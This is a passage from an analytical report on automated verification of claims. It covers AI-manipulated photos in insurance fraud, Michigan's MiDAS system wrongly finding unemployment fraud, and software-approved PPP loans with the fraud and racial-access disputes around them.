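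Its accounts show no sign of overpayment on that scale. Claims and handling costs fell from 67% of premiums to 60% in a year. But that ratio also falls when an insurer raises prices, has a year of mild weather or drops its riskier customers, so it could have fallen even if a moderate amount of fraud went undetected.

### What the fraud totals count

The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, reported in *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* that its members detected £1.16 billion of fraudulent claims in 2024, in just over 98,400 cases. Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* gives the 2025 total as £1.34 billion in 93,900 cases. The ABI calls this a rise of 14% in value and a fall of 2.7% in number, which implies that it has revised its 2024 figures to £1.18 billion and about 96,500 cases.

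Individual insurers report increases too. Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, which it calls a record. This was its first total to include Direct Line, a competitor it bought in July 2025, so the record is weak evidence that fraud is growing. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports 4,359 cases at the insurer over 12 months. Those cases averaged about £25,000, twice Aviva's £12,700, so the two companies are probably finding different kinds of fraud.

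All these figures count only the fraud that insurers found, so they can rise either because people made more or larger false claims, or because insurers examined more claims or caught a larger share of the false ones.

The insurer Admiral had one of the steepest increases. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* reports £50.9 million of detected fraud in 2024 and £86.8 million in 2025, a rise of 71%, and credits both more exaggeration by customers and better detection. Suppose Admiral caught 35% of fraud by value in 2024. That percentage is invented, since nobody knows the true one. The 2025 figure then fits two very different years:

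| | 2024 | 2025, if only detection improved | 2025, if only fraud grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud detected | 35% | 60% | 35% |
| All fraud | £145.4m | £145.4m | £248.0m |
| Detected | £50.9m | £86.8m | £86.8m |
| Undetected | £94.5m | £58.6m | £161.2m |

Admiral's losses from undetected fraud fell by £36 million in one case and rose by £67 million in the other, but the published total is the same in both.

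The ABI's head of fraud takes the national figures as a sign that fraudsters "are targeting much bigger payouts". That may be right, but the average value of detected cases would also rise if repair bills went up, or if insurers concentrated investigators on large claims while software paid the small ones. In travel insurance, the average fell by more than a third, to about £1,900, because detected cases rose by 85% and their total value by only 16%.

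The trade body's figures don't isolate AI because they sort cases by what the claimant did, and a claimant can exaggerate a loss with an image generator, an old photo editor or a false statement by phone. Exaggeration was the most common type in 2025, with 26,900 cases, and Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025) puts its value in 2024 at £466 million. An insurer may also catch a false claim through dashcam footage and never find out how the claimant made the picture. Aviva reports a growing number of AI-generated images, particularly in motor claims, but gives no count, and any count would leave out the images that insurers failed to detect.

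An insurer could estimate how often its software approves false claims by sending adjusters to check a random sample of approved claims. If 1,000 visits turned up 20 false claims, about 2% of approvals would be false accepts. At $150 a visit, the check would cost $150,000. Repeating it each year would show whether the rate was changing.

### Spotting an edited photograph

Admiral's examples include a designer watch that an AI filter made to look damaged, luggage photographs copied from the internet, and a damaged car that appeared in two claims with different number plates. Many of the images Admiral catches are amateurish, but this doesn't show that good forgeries are rare, because they are harder to catch.

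*The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, found that experienced professionals were only 50% accurate at telling AI-manipulated damage photographs from real ones, no better than guessing. Off-the-shelf detection software gave mixed results. Some tools examine metadata, the hidden record of when and how a camera took a picture, but a forger can easily get around this check. More advanced forensic tools often performed poorly too.

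This result weakens the case for human review as a remedy for false rejects. A reviewer who looks only at the same photograph may only add delay. A useful review needs other evidence, such as a garage's estimate or a conversation with the claimant.

Many insurers doubt that they can reliably detect faked evidence. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 300 American claims professionals, all managers or above, between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs or videos, but only 32% were very confident that they could detect deepfakes, which are realistic images or videos made with AI. Of all respondents, 66% believed that fraud with digital media goes undetected often or very often. Australian insurers admit that their defences have not kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork, according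 to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

Verisk sells fraud detection tools, so it benefits when insurers worry about fraud. The 66% also measures opinion, since no one can count undetected fraud. But some of the survey's findings don't help a seller of such tools. When asked about their main difficulties, 38% of the professionals said detection tools miss too many frauds, and 35% said the tools raise too many false alarms.

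The survey also found that 58% of insurers use image detectors made for the general public. A forger can therefore run a fake picture of a dent through the same detector, edit the picture until it passes, and then send it to the insurer. The failed attempts cost the forger nothing, and the insurer never sees them.

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists better ways to check claims. An insurer can ask for the original files, or for several photographs from different angles with an object of known size in the frame. It can also hold a live video call in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera, or return to inspecting damage in person. The video call seems especially promising because the adjuster again chooses what to look at and a dishonest claimant has to lie to a live person, which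 made people more honest in the Zurich experiment. However, software can also alter live video, and banks already have to deal with it. Each of these measures also uses up some of the time and money that automation saved.

### How many people would edit a claim?

Verisk also surveyed 1,000 American adults who own a smartphone, computer or tablet. When asked about a minor edit that would help a claim but break the insurer's rules, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to make it. The figure was 55% for Generation Z and 12% for baby boomers.

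The 36% probably includes many customers with a genuine loss who want a clearer picture of it, so it does not measure how many are willing to commit fraud. Asked which actions were acceptable, 52% approved of adjusting brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 39% approved of cropping out the background. Only 15% approved of editing a picture to exaggerate damage, 13% of creating a picture of damage that never happened, and 11% of changing the amount on an invoice. In Admiral's British survey, 13% admitted to inflating a claim.

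Harmless editing makes fraud harder to detect. Software that looks for any sign of alteration will flag a brightened photograph of a real dent. As more people edit their pictures, the software will raise more false alarms, even if neither it nor the amount of fraud changes.

### What a caught claimant loses

Most people who inflate a claim have also suffered a genuine loss, so the insurer can penalize the lie by refusing to pay for that loss too. Suppose a customer loses property worth $1,000 and claims $1,500. If the insurer refuses the whole claim when it discovers the lie, the customer risks $1,000 to gain $500, and exaggeration stops being profitable once the detection rate passes g/(g + F), which here is 500/1,500, or one third. If the insurer instead pays the genuine $1,000 and refuses only the extra $500, the customer risks nothing, and no imperfect check will deter someone who cares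 only about money.

Many American property policies become entirely void after an intentional false statement. Debevoise, which quotes a typical clause, says that in practice insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim when their proof of fraud is not definitive, and may refuse the whole claim when the evidence is strong. Customers may sue if they can argue that the insurer overreached, and regulators may scrutinize insurers that turn out to have refused honest claims. Aviva reports that it rejects entire home claims when it finds exaggeration.

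Refusing an inflated claim in full is a cheap way to deter exaggeration, but it makes mistakes more expensive for honest customers. If the software wrongly marks an honest $1,000 claim as inflated, the customer loses the full $1,000.

Someone who invents a loss has no genuine claim to forfeit, so only other penalties can deter them. Aviva and its brands secured more than 37 years of prison and suspended sentences in 2025, which comes to less than a day for each suspect claim they detected that year. A more common penalty may be listing on the Insurance Fraud Register, which makes it very hard to buy insurance in Britain, but a fraudster can avoid this by applying under a false name.

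### Who pays for a false accept

The insurer pays first, but it often shares the loss with reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Under a proportional contract, a reinsurer receives a fixed share of the premiums and pays the same share of the claims. Reinsurers covered about 55% of Lemonade's business until the end of June 2025, about 20% for the following year, and about 18% from July 2026. A false claim of $1,500 would have cost the company $675 under the oldest of these contracts and costs it $1,230 today, so it now has more reason to check claims. If claims rise, reinsurers can ask for better terms at the next renewal, which makes them less forgiving than a public guarantee.

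Over time, other policyholders bear most of the loss through higher premiums. If 5% of Lemonade's payments went to undetected fraud (another invented figure), that would add about $12 a year to the cost of insuring each customer. Customers would barely notice the increase and could do little about it. The insurer can reduce the fraud, so it is probably the cheapest cost avoider in Calabresi's sense. But it has less reason to try if its competitors have the same problem and everyone's prices rise together.

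Insurance prices may also be slow to reflect the fraud. Insurers set aside reserves for future claims based partly on past experience, and Debevoise warns that a wave of image fraud would make those estimates less reliable. A company that reserves too little must later cover the shortfall with money from its shareholders or customers.

### What honest claimants pay

Among the claims professionals in Verisk's survey, 45% expected stricter demands for proof within three to five years because of digital media fraud, 35% higher premiums, 35% slower claims, and 26% more disputes and refusals. Policyholders as a group pay the higher premiums. The extra demands for proof, delays, disputes and refusals fall on people who have just had an accident or a burglary, and insurers' fraud totals don't include these burdens.

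The new demands will be harder to meet for customers who have thrown away a receipt, own an old phone with a poor camera, or repaired a leak before photographing it from three angles. Some will accept a lower offer or give up the claim. In the insurer's accounts, an honest customer's abandoned claim can look much like a fraud that the stricter checks deterred.

*Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the director of investigation at a British claims firm is also concerned that people are dismissing real footage as AI. Consumers share this concern. When Verisk asked them about AI-driven fraud, 36% said a top worry was having a legitimate claim refused because a photograph or document was wrongly flagged. Only higher premiums ranked above it, at 42%.

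Hughes (2026) warns in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* that chatbots can also get honest claimants into trouble. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a claim might send a letter without noticing that it overstates the damage. The insurer would see a false statement and have to decide whether the customer intended it.

A wrong finding of fraud can spread from one insurer to others. Only 27% of the professionals in Verisk's survey thought that insurers share data about suspicious media effectively. Better sharing would help insurers catch a forgery sent to ten companies, but it would also spread a mistaken warning about an honest person to all ten. British policyholders can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, but this takes time, and a person with a small claim may not think it worth the effort.

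### Rental cars and the customer's bill

Some car rental companies, including Hertz, use software to check returned cars for damage. Cameras photograph each car before and after the rental, and the software compares the images. If it finds a new mark, the company can bill the customer. The company asking for payment therefore also runs the check used to decide whether the customer owes it.

The scanner can help an honest renter. An employee with a paper diagram may overlook a scratch and later blame the next customer for it, whereas good earlier images show that the scratch was already there. But dirt, water or a reflection might look like damage, and the customer may have left for the airport by the time the bill arrives.

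As a hypothetical example, suppose that 3% of 100,000 returned cars have new damage, and that the scanner flags 90% of the damaged cars and 2% of the undamaged ones. It would flag 2,700 damaged cars and 1,940 undamaged ones, so about 42% of the bills would be wrong. At $250 each, customers who returned undamaged cars would be billed $485,000 in total. The base rate matters here just as it does for insurance claims.

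An insurer loses money when its software wrongly approves a claim, so it has a reason to fix the software, whereas a rental company gains money when its scanner wrongly finds damage and the customer pays without arguing. Having an employee check the 4,640 flagged cars at $5 each would cost $23,200. That is far less than the wrongful bills, but the company would be spending it to reduce its own income. It may still do so to avoid bad publicity or losing customers.

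The law could give the company a stronger reason to prevent errors by multiplying the damages, as Schäfer and Schönenberger suggest for harms that few victims pursue. If one in four wrongly billed customers disputed a $250 charge, the company would have to pay each one who did $1,000 before the errors stopped being profitable.

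## Michigan's automated fraud findings in unemployment insurance

A government that fines the people it accuses can gain from false accusations. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to do the work of its fraud examiners. Until August 2015, the agency could use MiDAS to accuse a person of fraud, find them guilty, fine them and start collecting the money before any employee had looked at the case. The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them.

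### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

People who draw unemployment benefits must report any wages they earn, and some hide a new job to keep their benefits. Michigan used an automated system, MiDAS, to look for them. Judge Alice Batchelder describes its methods in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. At that stage of the case she had to read the evidence in the claimants' favour, but the two judges in the majority accepted that the system had many of the defects she listed.

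An investigation began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between benefits and wages. Employers reported wages by quarter, so MiDAS divided each total by 13 and treated the result as weekly pay. Batchelder gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would record $100 in wages for every week of the quarter and flag her for possibly hiding wages in January. To clear herself, she would have to disprove a weekly wage that was not on any of her payslips.

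MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that never mentioned fraud. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Its eight possible answers included "I needed the money", but none meant that the person had qualified for benefits. Three of the answers led to a finding of fraud, four led to a finding of overpayment by mistake, and only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

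MiDAS also issued a fraud finding against any claimant who didn't reply within ten days. Federal investigators found that most of the automatic fraud findings came about this way. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years and sent letters to the address on file. Thousands came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow them up. If honest and dishonest people miss letters equally often, not replying is no evidence of fraud.

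The agency sent each fraud finding as three letters in separate envelopes, none of which mentioned the others. The claimant had 30 days to protest. The letters gave a phone number for questions, but the state auditor found that the agency left more than 90% of calls to that number unanswered. Claimants who reached a hearing often had no information about the evidence against them.

Michigan charged a penalty of four times the benefits, on top of repayment and interest of 1% a month. Most states charged a penalty of 10% to 15%. In Batchelder's example, a claimant who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232, made up of the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest.

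If a claimant didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and part of their wages. The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how MiDAS started the tax seizures automatically. The head of the collection unit had no power to stop collection, and her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service. Kristen Mendyk, a plaintiff, learned that she owed $32,758 only when she applied for benefits again three years later. By then the agency had taken her tax refunds and some of her wages.

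The agency sometimes collected money even from people who had appealed on time. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September it decided that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

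### How many findings were wrong

News reports often cite a 93% error rate for MiDAS. The figure comes from the agency's own first review, although Batchelder credits it to the state auditor. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that the agency examined 22,427 cases, and the Associated Press (2017) reports that 20,965 findings were overturned and 1,462 upheld.

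The complete review produced a lower figure. Its results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the department that then ran unemployment insurance:

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
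| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 | 44,100 |

If the first 22,427 cases all belong in the computer-only column, the agency reversed about 74% of the others in that column.

The department said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. They still owed the original benefits, which in Batchelder's example would be $400 instead of $2,000 before interest. But the fraud findings were false rejects, because the agency had treated honest mistakes as lies.

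Some of the reversals may have cleared people who did cheat. When a finding was based on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not cooperate. The 85% is therefore the share of findings that the agency could not defend, and the share of people who were innocent may be somewhat lower.

The 44% in the investigator column is a reason for caution about human review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The employees and the software both used this faulty figure, so their errors were correlated. The investigators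 may have prevented other errors, but comparing the two columns can't show how many, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random.

Appeals corrected few of these mistakes because they settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of all the fraud findings from the MiDAS period. Fraud findings held up in 8% of appeals, according to a state audit described in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). An agency that judged its software by the number of successful appeals would have missed most of the software's errors.

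### What the agency gained from a wrong finding

Penalties and interest went into a state fund that held a little over $3 million in 2011 and about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). MiDAS had cost $47 million. The fund began growing before MiDAS and includes valid penalties, so its growth overstates what the state gained from errors. But the state came to rely on the money. Legislators took $10 million from the fund in 2016 to help balance the budget, and SBAM, a small business association, reports that the next budget used $68 million.

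Suppose the agency wrongly finds fraud in a claim worth $1,000 and demands $5,000 before interest. Even if it collects from only one person in ten (an invented figure), it receives $500 per case on average until somebody reverses the finding. Paying an investigator $150 to clear the claimant would leave the agency $650 worse off, because it would also forgo the $500.

A high number of cases could also bring in federal money. The Department of Labor pays states extra when their workload is high, and the formal decisions they send to claimants count towards that workload. FOX 17's *Is the UIA raking in millions of federal dollars it doesn’t deserve?* (2015) reports that Michigan received $10.9 million of the $29 million paid to all states in the first quarter of 2015. Steve Gray, an advocate for unemployed workers, had received 30 separate decisions about one client. The Department of Labor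 put Michigan's payments for the next two quarters under review.

Officials had little financial reason to fix the system, though none of this proves that they designed it to raise money. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the decision rules that produced fraud findings and that his advice "went unheeded". The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Outside pressure probably did more to bring about the full review. WDET's *Levin* reports that Congressman Sander Levin warned that Michigan could lose more than $100 million in federal funding unless it re-examined its cases.

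The model of deterrence does give a reason for the heavy penalty. If caught liars must repay their benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, lying stops being profitable once the detection rate passes 20%. With a 15% penalty, the threshold is 87%. But the penalty deters less when honest people are also fined. If the agency wrongly fined 10% of honest claimants, the 20% threshold would rise to 28%. Searching through six years of old claims also can't deter lies that people have already told.

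The refunds totaled $20.8 million. In the first batch of reversals, 2,571 people, about an eighth of those cleared, received $5.4 million, or about $2,100 each. In many other cases the agency had not yet collected anything, but an uncollected debt could still do harm. Three of the four people who remained in the federal lawsuit went bankrupt, which a refund does not reverse.

### Who was liable

In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled an early federal lawsuit by promising to change its procedures, without paying damages. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the terms, which include sending fraud decisions by post as well as email and delaying collection while an appeal is pending.

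In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sought money from the state. The agency first argued that they had sued too late. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit began when a person first lost property, which meant that Bauserman and another man had sued in time but a third had not. In July 2022, four of the seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test that lower courts had used and denied damages under it.

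The court did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights, and no trial followed. The state spent $20 million that autumn to settle a class action over MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan. The settlement shifted part of the loss from the people MiDAS had accused to the public.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal case filed in 2017, five people sued three contractors and 19 agency employees for taking their property without due process. The appeals court allowed that claim to proceed in 2019. The trial court then refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, because it would have had to determine individually who had received notice. In 2021 it dismissed one plaintiff's claim but kept two officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, and two contractors in the case. FAST Enterprises had helped to create MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions had managed the project.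 The contractors argued that they had not caused the injuries, but the judge found enough evidence for a jury to decide the question.

In June 2023, the appeals court ruled two to one that the two officials were not liable. Under American law, officials do not pay damages unless they violated a clearly established right, and the majority found no earlier case that had established one here. It noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no current benefits, that the agency had sent them notices, and that they could have appealed before it took any money. The majority conceded that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". Batchelder replied that the harm occurred when MiDAS issued fraud findings against the plaintiffs, and that a jury should decide whether the questionnaires gave them fair warning.

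*Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the contractors settled and that the plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2024. The public summary doesn't give the settlement amount. No court decided whether the contractors owed anything to people their software had wrongly accused.

### The pandemic and the case for automation

When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, Michigan received far more claims than its staff could check. Dale (2023), a letter from the agency's later director, puts the total at nearly 6 million claims from 3.5 million workers. In May 2020, the agency stopped payment on 640,000 claims because it had trouble verifying claimants' identities. The State of Michigan estimated that resolving them by hand at the usual pace would take at least twelve months, which is too long for honest claimants who need the money for rent.

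Bridge Michigan reports that the state's unemployment insurance agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS to process claims faster. The agency's director at the time was Steve Gray, the advocate who had helped expose the false fraud findings.

The Detroit Free Press reported that Michigan had paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) cites an audit that found more than $6 billion in overpayments on claims the agency should have flagged as possible fraud. Neither figure is an exact count of stolen money, because the first is a maximum and the second may include payments to honest people who were ineligible. Even the lower figure is almost 300 times the MiDAS refunds.

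The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered, which is between 1% and 2% of the estimated losses. Employers finance the state's unemployment trust fund, so they bear part of the unrecovered losses.

These losses are a strong argument for using software to check claims before paying them, but a weaker one for letting software decide that someone lied. A program can compare a name and a Social Security number with official records in seconds, but wage records can't show whether a person who reported the wrong amount meant to deceive. Holding a payment also harms honest people, though less than a fourfold penalty does. In December 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in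 nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claimants were presumably impostors and others were still waiting for money they were owed.

### The process since 2015

Since August 2015, trained employees have made every finding of fraud. Software can still flag a case, but an employee investigates it and contacts the claimant or employer for more information if necessary. A state judge has barred the agency from collecting overpayments while a claimant appeals, according to The Michigan Star's *Audit*. Workers and employers who appeal can get free legal advice through an agency programme, which had added six advocates by the end of 2023.

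MiDAS stayed in use for other work, and some of its errors went against the state. The Michigan Star also reports that programming faults led the agency to undercount fraud penalties by at least 49.4%. WCMU (2024) reported in April that the agency was preparing to replace MiDAS in two phases with a system from the consulting firm Deloitte. State auditors had already warned that similar failures would continue under any new system unless the agency improved its controls and people's role in them.

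## Pandemic business loans approved by software

Michigan's unemployment agency collected money from people it had wrongly accused. In the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), the largest small-business support scheme in American history, verifiers instead gained when they wrongly approved fraudulent borrowers. Private lenders earned a fee on each loan they approved, and the government covered the loss if the borrower was a fraud. Online lenders, often called fintechs, used software to approve loans quickly and in huge numbers. One group of researchers found signs of fraud concentrated at these lenders. Another found that automation brought loans to Black-owned businesses that many banks had turned away.

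### A fee for each approval

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme's terms. A business could borrow 2.5 times its pre-pandemic monthly payroll. The government forgave the loan if the business spent it on eligible costs, including at least 60% on payroll, so for most borrowers it was in effect a grant. Between April 2020 and May 2021, 5,467 lenders made 11.8 million loans worth about $800 billion.

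The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency in charge, did little more than check for duplicate loans. Its rules required lenders only to confirm that they had received the borrower's certifications, confirm that they had received some evidence of employees on the payroll in February 2020, check the payroll figure against the borrower's own documents, and follow anti-money-laundering law, which includes establishing who a customer is ("know your customer", or KYC). Lenders did not have to ask anyone else whether the payroll documents were genuine.

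Congress also protected lenders that relied on false documents. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, let a lender rely on whatever an applicant submitted, as long as the applicant attested that it was accurate. The government could not penalize a lender that did so in good faith and met its other legal duties. Some mortgage lenders get similar protection by contract. Under a December 2020 change, borrowers of up to $150,000 could have their loans forgiven by submitting a one-page form without supporting documents.

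In 2020, the SBA paid lenders a fee of 5% on PPP loans up to $350,000 and a lower percentage on larger ones. The programme counted only the first $100,000 of each person's annual pay, so someone who worked alone could borrow at most $20,833. A lender could lose all of an ordinary loan of that size to a fraudster, but under the PPP it earned a $1,042 fee and the government repaid the loan. The SBA could take back the fee if it later found fraud, but it still guaranteed the loan.

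A $2 software check was still worth running under the 90% guarantee in the earlier inspection game. But a PPP lender saved nothing by catching a fraud and gave up $1,042, so even a free check would have reduced its income. Lenders had other reasons to check, such as protecting their reputation, satisfying regulators and keeping their good-faith protection, but these mattered more to some lenders than to others.

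### Signs of fraud in public records

In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) compared loan records from the $793 billion programme with other data to look for four main signs of misreporting. One was a corporation or limited liability company that did not appear in state business registers, since these businesses have to register with a state. Another was several borrowing businesses at the same home address.

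The third sign was implausible pay. A loan equals 2.5 months of payroll, so its size reveals the average pay the borrower claimed. For example, a $20,000 loan to a business with one worker implies a salary of $96,000. The researchers flagged loans where the implied pay was far above the norm for the industry and area.

The fourth was a job count that conflicted with an application to another relief programme, the Economic Injury Disaster Loan advance. The advance paid $1,000 per employee, up to $10,000, which gave applicants a reason to exaggerate how many people they employed. Many borrowers claimed ten employees on their advance application but only themselves on their PPP application. At least one of the two applications was probably false, though not necessarily the one for the PPP loan.

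*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, prepared for a 2022 House hearing, estimates that 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion were questionable, about 12% of the loans and 8% of the money. The estimate rises to $117.3 billion when it uses a slightly lower threshold for suspicious pay and includes loans that exceeded the number of businesses the Census had recorded in an industry and county.

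*Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, published by the McCombs School of Business, where Griffin and Kruger teach, reports that 23% of fintech loans were flagged. The twelve lenders with the most misreporting were all fintechs. Griffin testified that fintech loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent as other loans. That ratio seems too large to come from the flag rates alone, and it may count only loans on which a second sign confirmed the first. A stricter count of this kind in Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan's 2021 draft raised the ratio from 2.7 to 4.7.

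The researchers used seven further measures to test whether the flags indicated fraud or harmless oddities. One test used the $100,000 cap on pay, because that was the most profitable salary to invent. The share of flagged loans rose as claimed pay approached the cap, especially at fintechs. Honest high earners would also reach the cap, but there is no obvious reason for their companies to be missing from state registers.

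The researchers also found groups of nearly identical loans, including 938 loans of exactly $20,000 each for miscellaneous crop farming in downtown Chicago. Flagged borrowers were more likely than others to have a felony record. The felony comparison is a weaker test, because conviction rates and the kinds of business people run also differ between racial and income groups.

Fintechs made less than 5% of loans in the first round and more than 80% by May 2021. Suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme, and the researchers flagged 25% of the fintech loans made in the last month. Lenders with high rates of misreporting in 2020 lent more in 2021 and had even higher misreporting rates that year.

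Borrowers also had little to fear afterwards. When Griffin testified, prosecutors had brought cases over fewer than one in 10,000 of the flagged loans, and the SBA was forgiving more than 90% of them. At that rate of prosecution, a false claim for $20,833 would be profitable on average unless the penalty exceeded $208 million. This estimate is rough because some flagged borrowers were honest and more prosecutions could follow, but no realistic fine could offset so small a chance of punishment.

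### Disputes over the estimates

Fintechs attacked the data in a letter and asked the university to stop the study's release, according to the McCombs School of Business. Future Nexus, an industry publication, objected that the study neglected how fintechs had widened access to the programme. It cited a Federal Reserve survey in which existing clients received more than 90% of large banks' PPP lending, compared with 30% at fintechs. This is a good reason to let fintechs take part, but it doesn't explain why so many of their borrowers were missing from state registers.

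Griffin disputed another common defence, that Congress accepted some fraud in order to get the money out fast. He argued that fraud should then have been worst in the first weeks, but it increased as the emergency eased and lenders gained experience. He also rejected the idea that fintechs simply had a different mix of customers. Their rates of misreporting were higher for every type of borrower, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for loan and borrower characteristics.

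Howell and colleagues argue that the four signs can also appear on honest loans to small firms, especially Black-owned ones. People who run a business alone often don't have to register it. Owners of small firms are more likely to work from an apartment building, where several businesses may share an address. The test for implausible pay flags loans where pay is at least three times the industry average. Because the programme capped pay at $100,000, the test can flag a loan only in industries where average pay is below about $33,000.

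The point about registration seems mistaken, because the 2021 draft applied that test only to corporations and limited liability companies, which do have to register. The other points are harder to dismiss, and they also apply to the growth in flags in 2021. The government changed the rules that February to give very small firms priority, so some of the growth could reflect more honest borrowers of the kind the tests tend to flag.

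The $64.2 billion could therefore be too high or too low. It includes some honest loans, and it leaves out loans to borrowers who had a real business and payroll but didn't need the money, or who spent it on something the programme did not allow.

Complaints to the SBA's fraud hotline also suggest a serious problem. The American Bankers Association reports that the hotline received more than 54,000 complaints about the PPP by December 2021, compared with 52 about the roughly 51,000 loans in an ordinary SBA programme in 2019. The PPP made many more loans, but even after adjusting for this, its rate of complaints per loan was about 4.5 times as high.

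### Applicants the banks turned away

Howell and colleagues studied who received the loans. They estimated each owner's race from name, location and other details, because most borrowers had not reported it. Their main sample covers 4.2 million first loans made before the rule change in February 2021, so it excludes the months when Griffin and colleagues found the most suspicious lending.

| | Share of all loans | Share of loans to Black-owned firms | Black-owned firms' share of the lender's loans |
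|---|---|---|---|
| Fintechs | 17.4% | 53.6% | 26.5% |
| Four largest banks | 15.9% | 11.4% | 6.2% |
| Small banks | 23.9% | 9.1% | 3.3% |

The fee structure explains part of this pattern. The average loan to a Black-owned firm was $24,315, and the lender's fee on a loan of that size was $1,216. The average loan to a White-owned firm was $110,317, on which the fee would be $5,516. A bank that processed applications by hand and had far more than it could handle earned more by serving larger businesses first. Software made small loans cheap to process, and online lenders could also reach places with few bank branches.

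Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely to borrow from a fintech than other firms of the same size, industry and location that borrowed in the same week. To find out whether banks were refusing them, the researchers used about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that chose which lender received each application. Fintechs approved Black-owned firms at the same rate as similar firms, but conventional lenders were 3.9 points less likely to lend to them. Black-owned firms that Lendio sent to a conventional lender were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no PPP loan at all. If these applicants were honest, they were false rejects, and many of the verifiers who turned them away were people.

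The strongest evidence about automation comes from 20 small and medium-sized banks that hired outside firms to process their Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) applications by software. At Biz2Credit, one of these firms, the software checked documents, looked for fraud and made a decision, while customers still applied through the bank's website. After the banks automated, the average share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses rose from 4.4% to 12%. The increase was 6 percentage points larger than at similar banks that had not automated, or 4.3 points larger after adjusting for loan size and type of business.

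Fraud could explain the gap between lenders if Black-owned firms submitted more false applications and banks were stricter than fintechs. Howell and colleagues found little support for this. Of 191 owners of firms in federal fraud cases, 8.4% were Black, compared with 8.6% in the whole sample. But the 8.4% represents only about 16 people, and prosecutors do not choose cases at random, so the true fraud rates could differ somewhat.

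A comparison between banks is more persuasive. The four largest banks have the most advanced systems for detecting financial crime, yet for similar loans, Black-owned firms were only 0.8 percentage points less likely than other firms to borrow from them. At small and medium-sized banks, the gap was 8.1 points. Howell and colleagues suspect that prejudice among bank staff partly explains the gap, because it was larger in areas that scored higher on measures of hostility towards Black people.

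Both research groups have commercial ties. One of Howell's co-authors works for Ocrolus, which processes financial documents for lenders, and Griffin owns a consulting firm that investigates financial fraud. Their main findings are still compatible, because a lender can process applications without regard to race and also pay too little attention to whether the applicants' businesses exist.

### Fintechs that had more to lose

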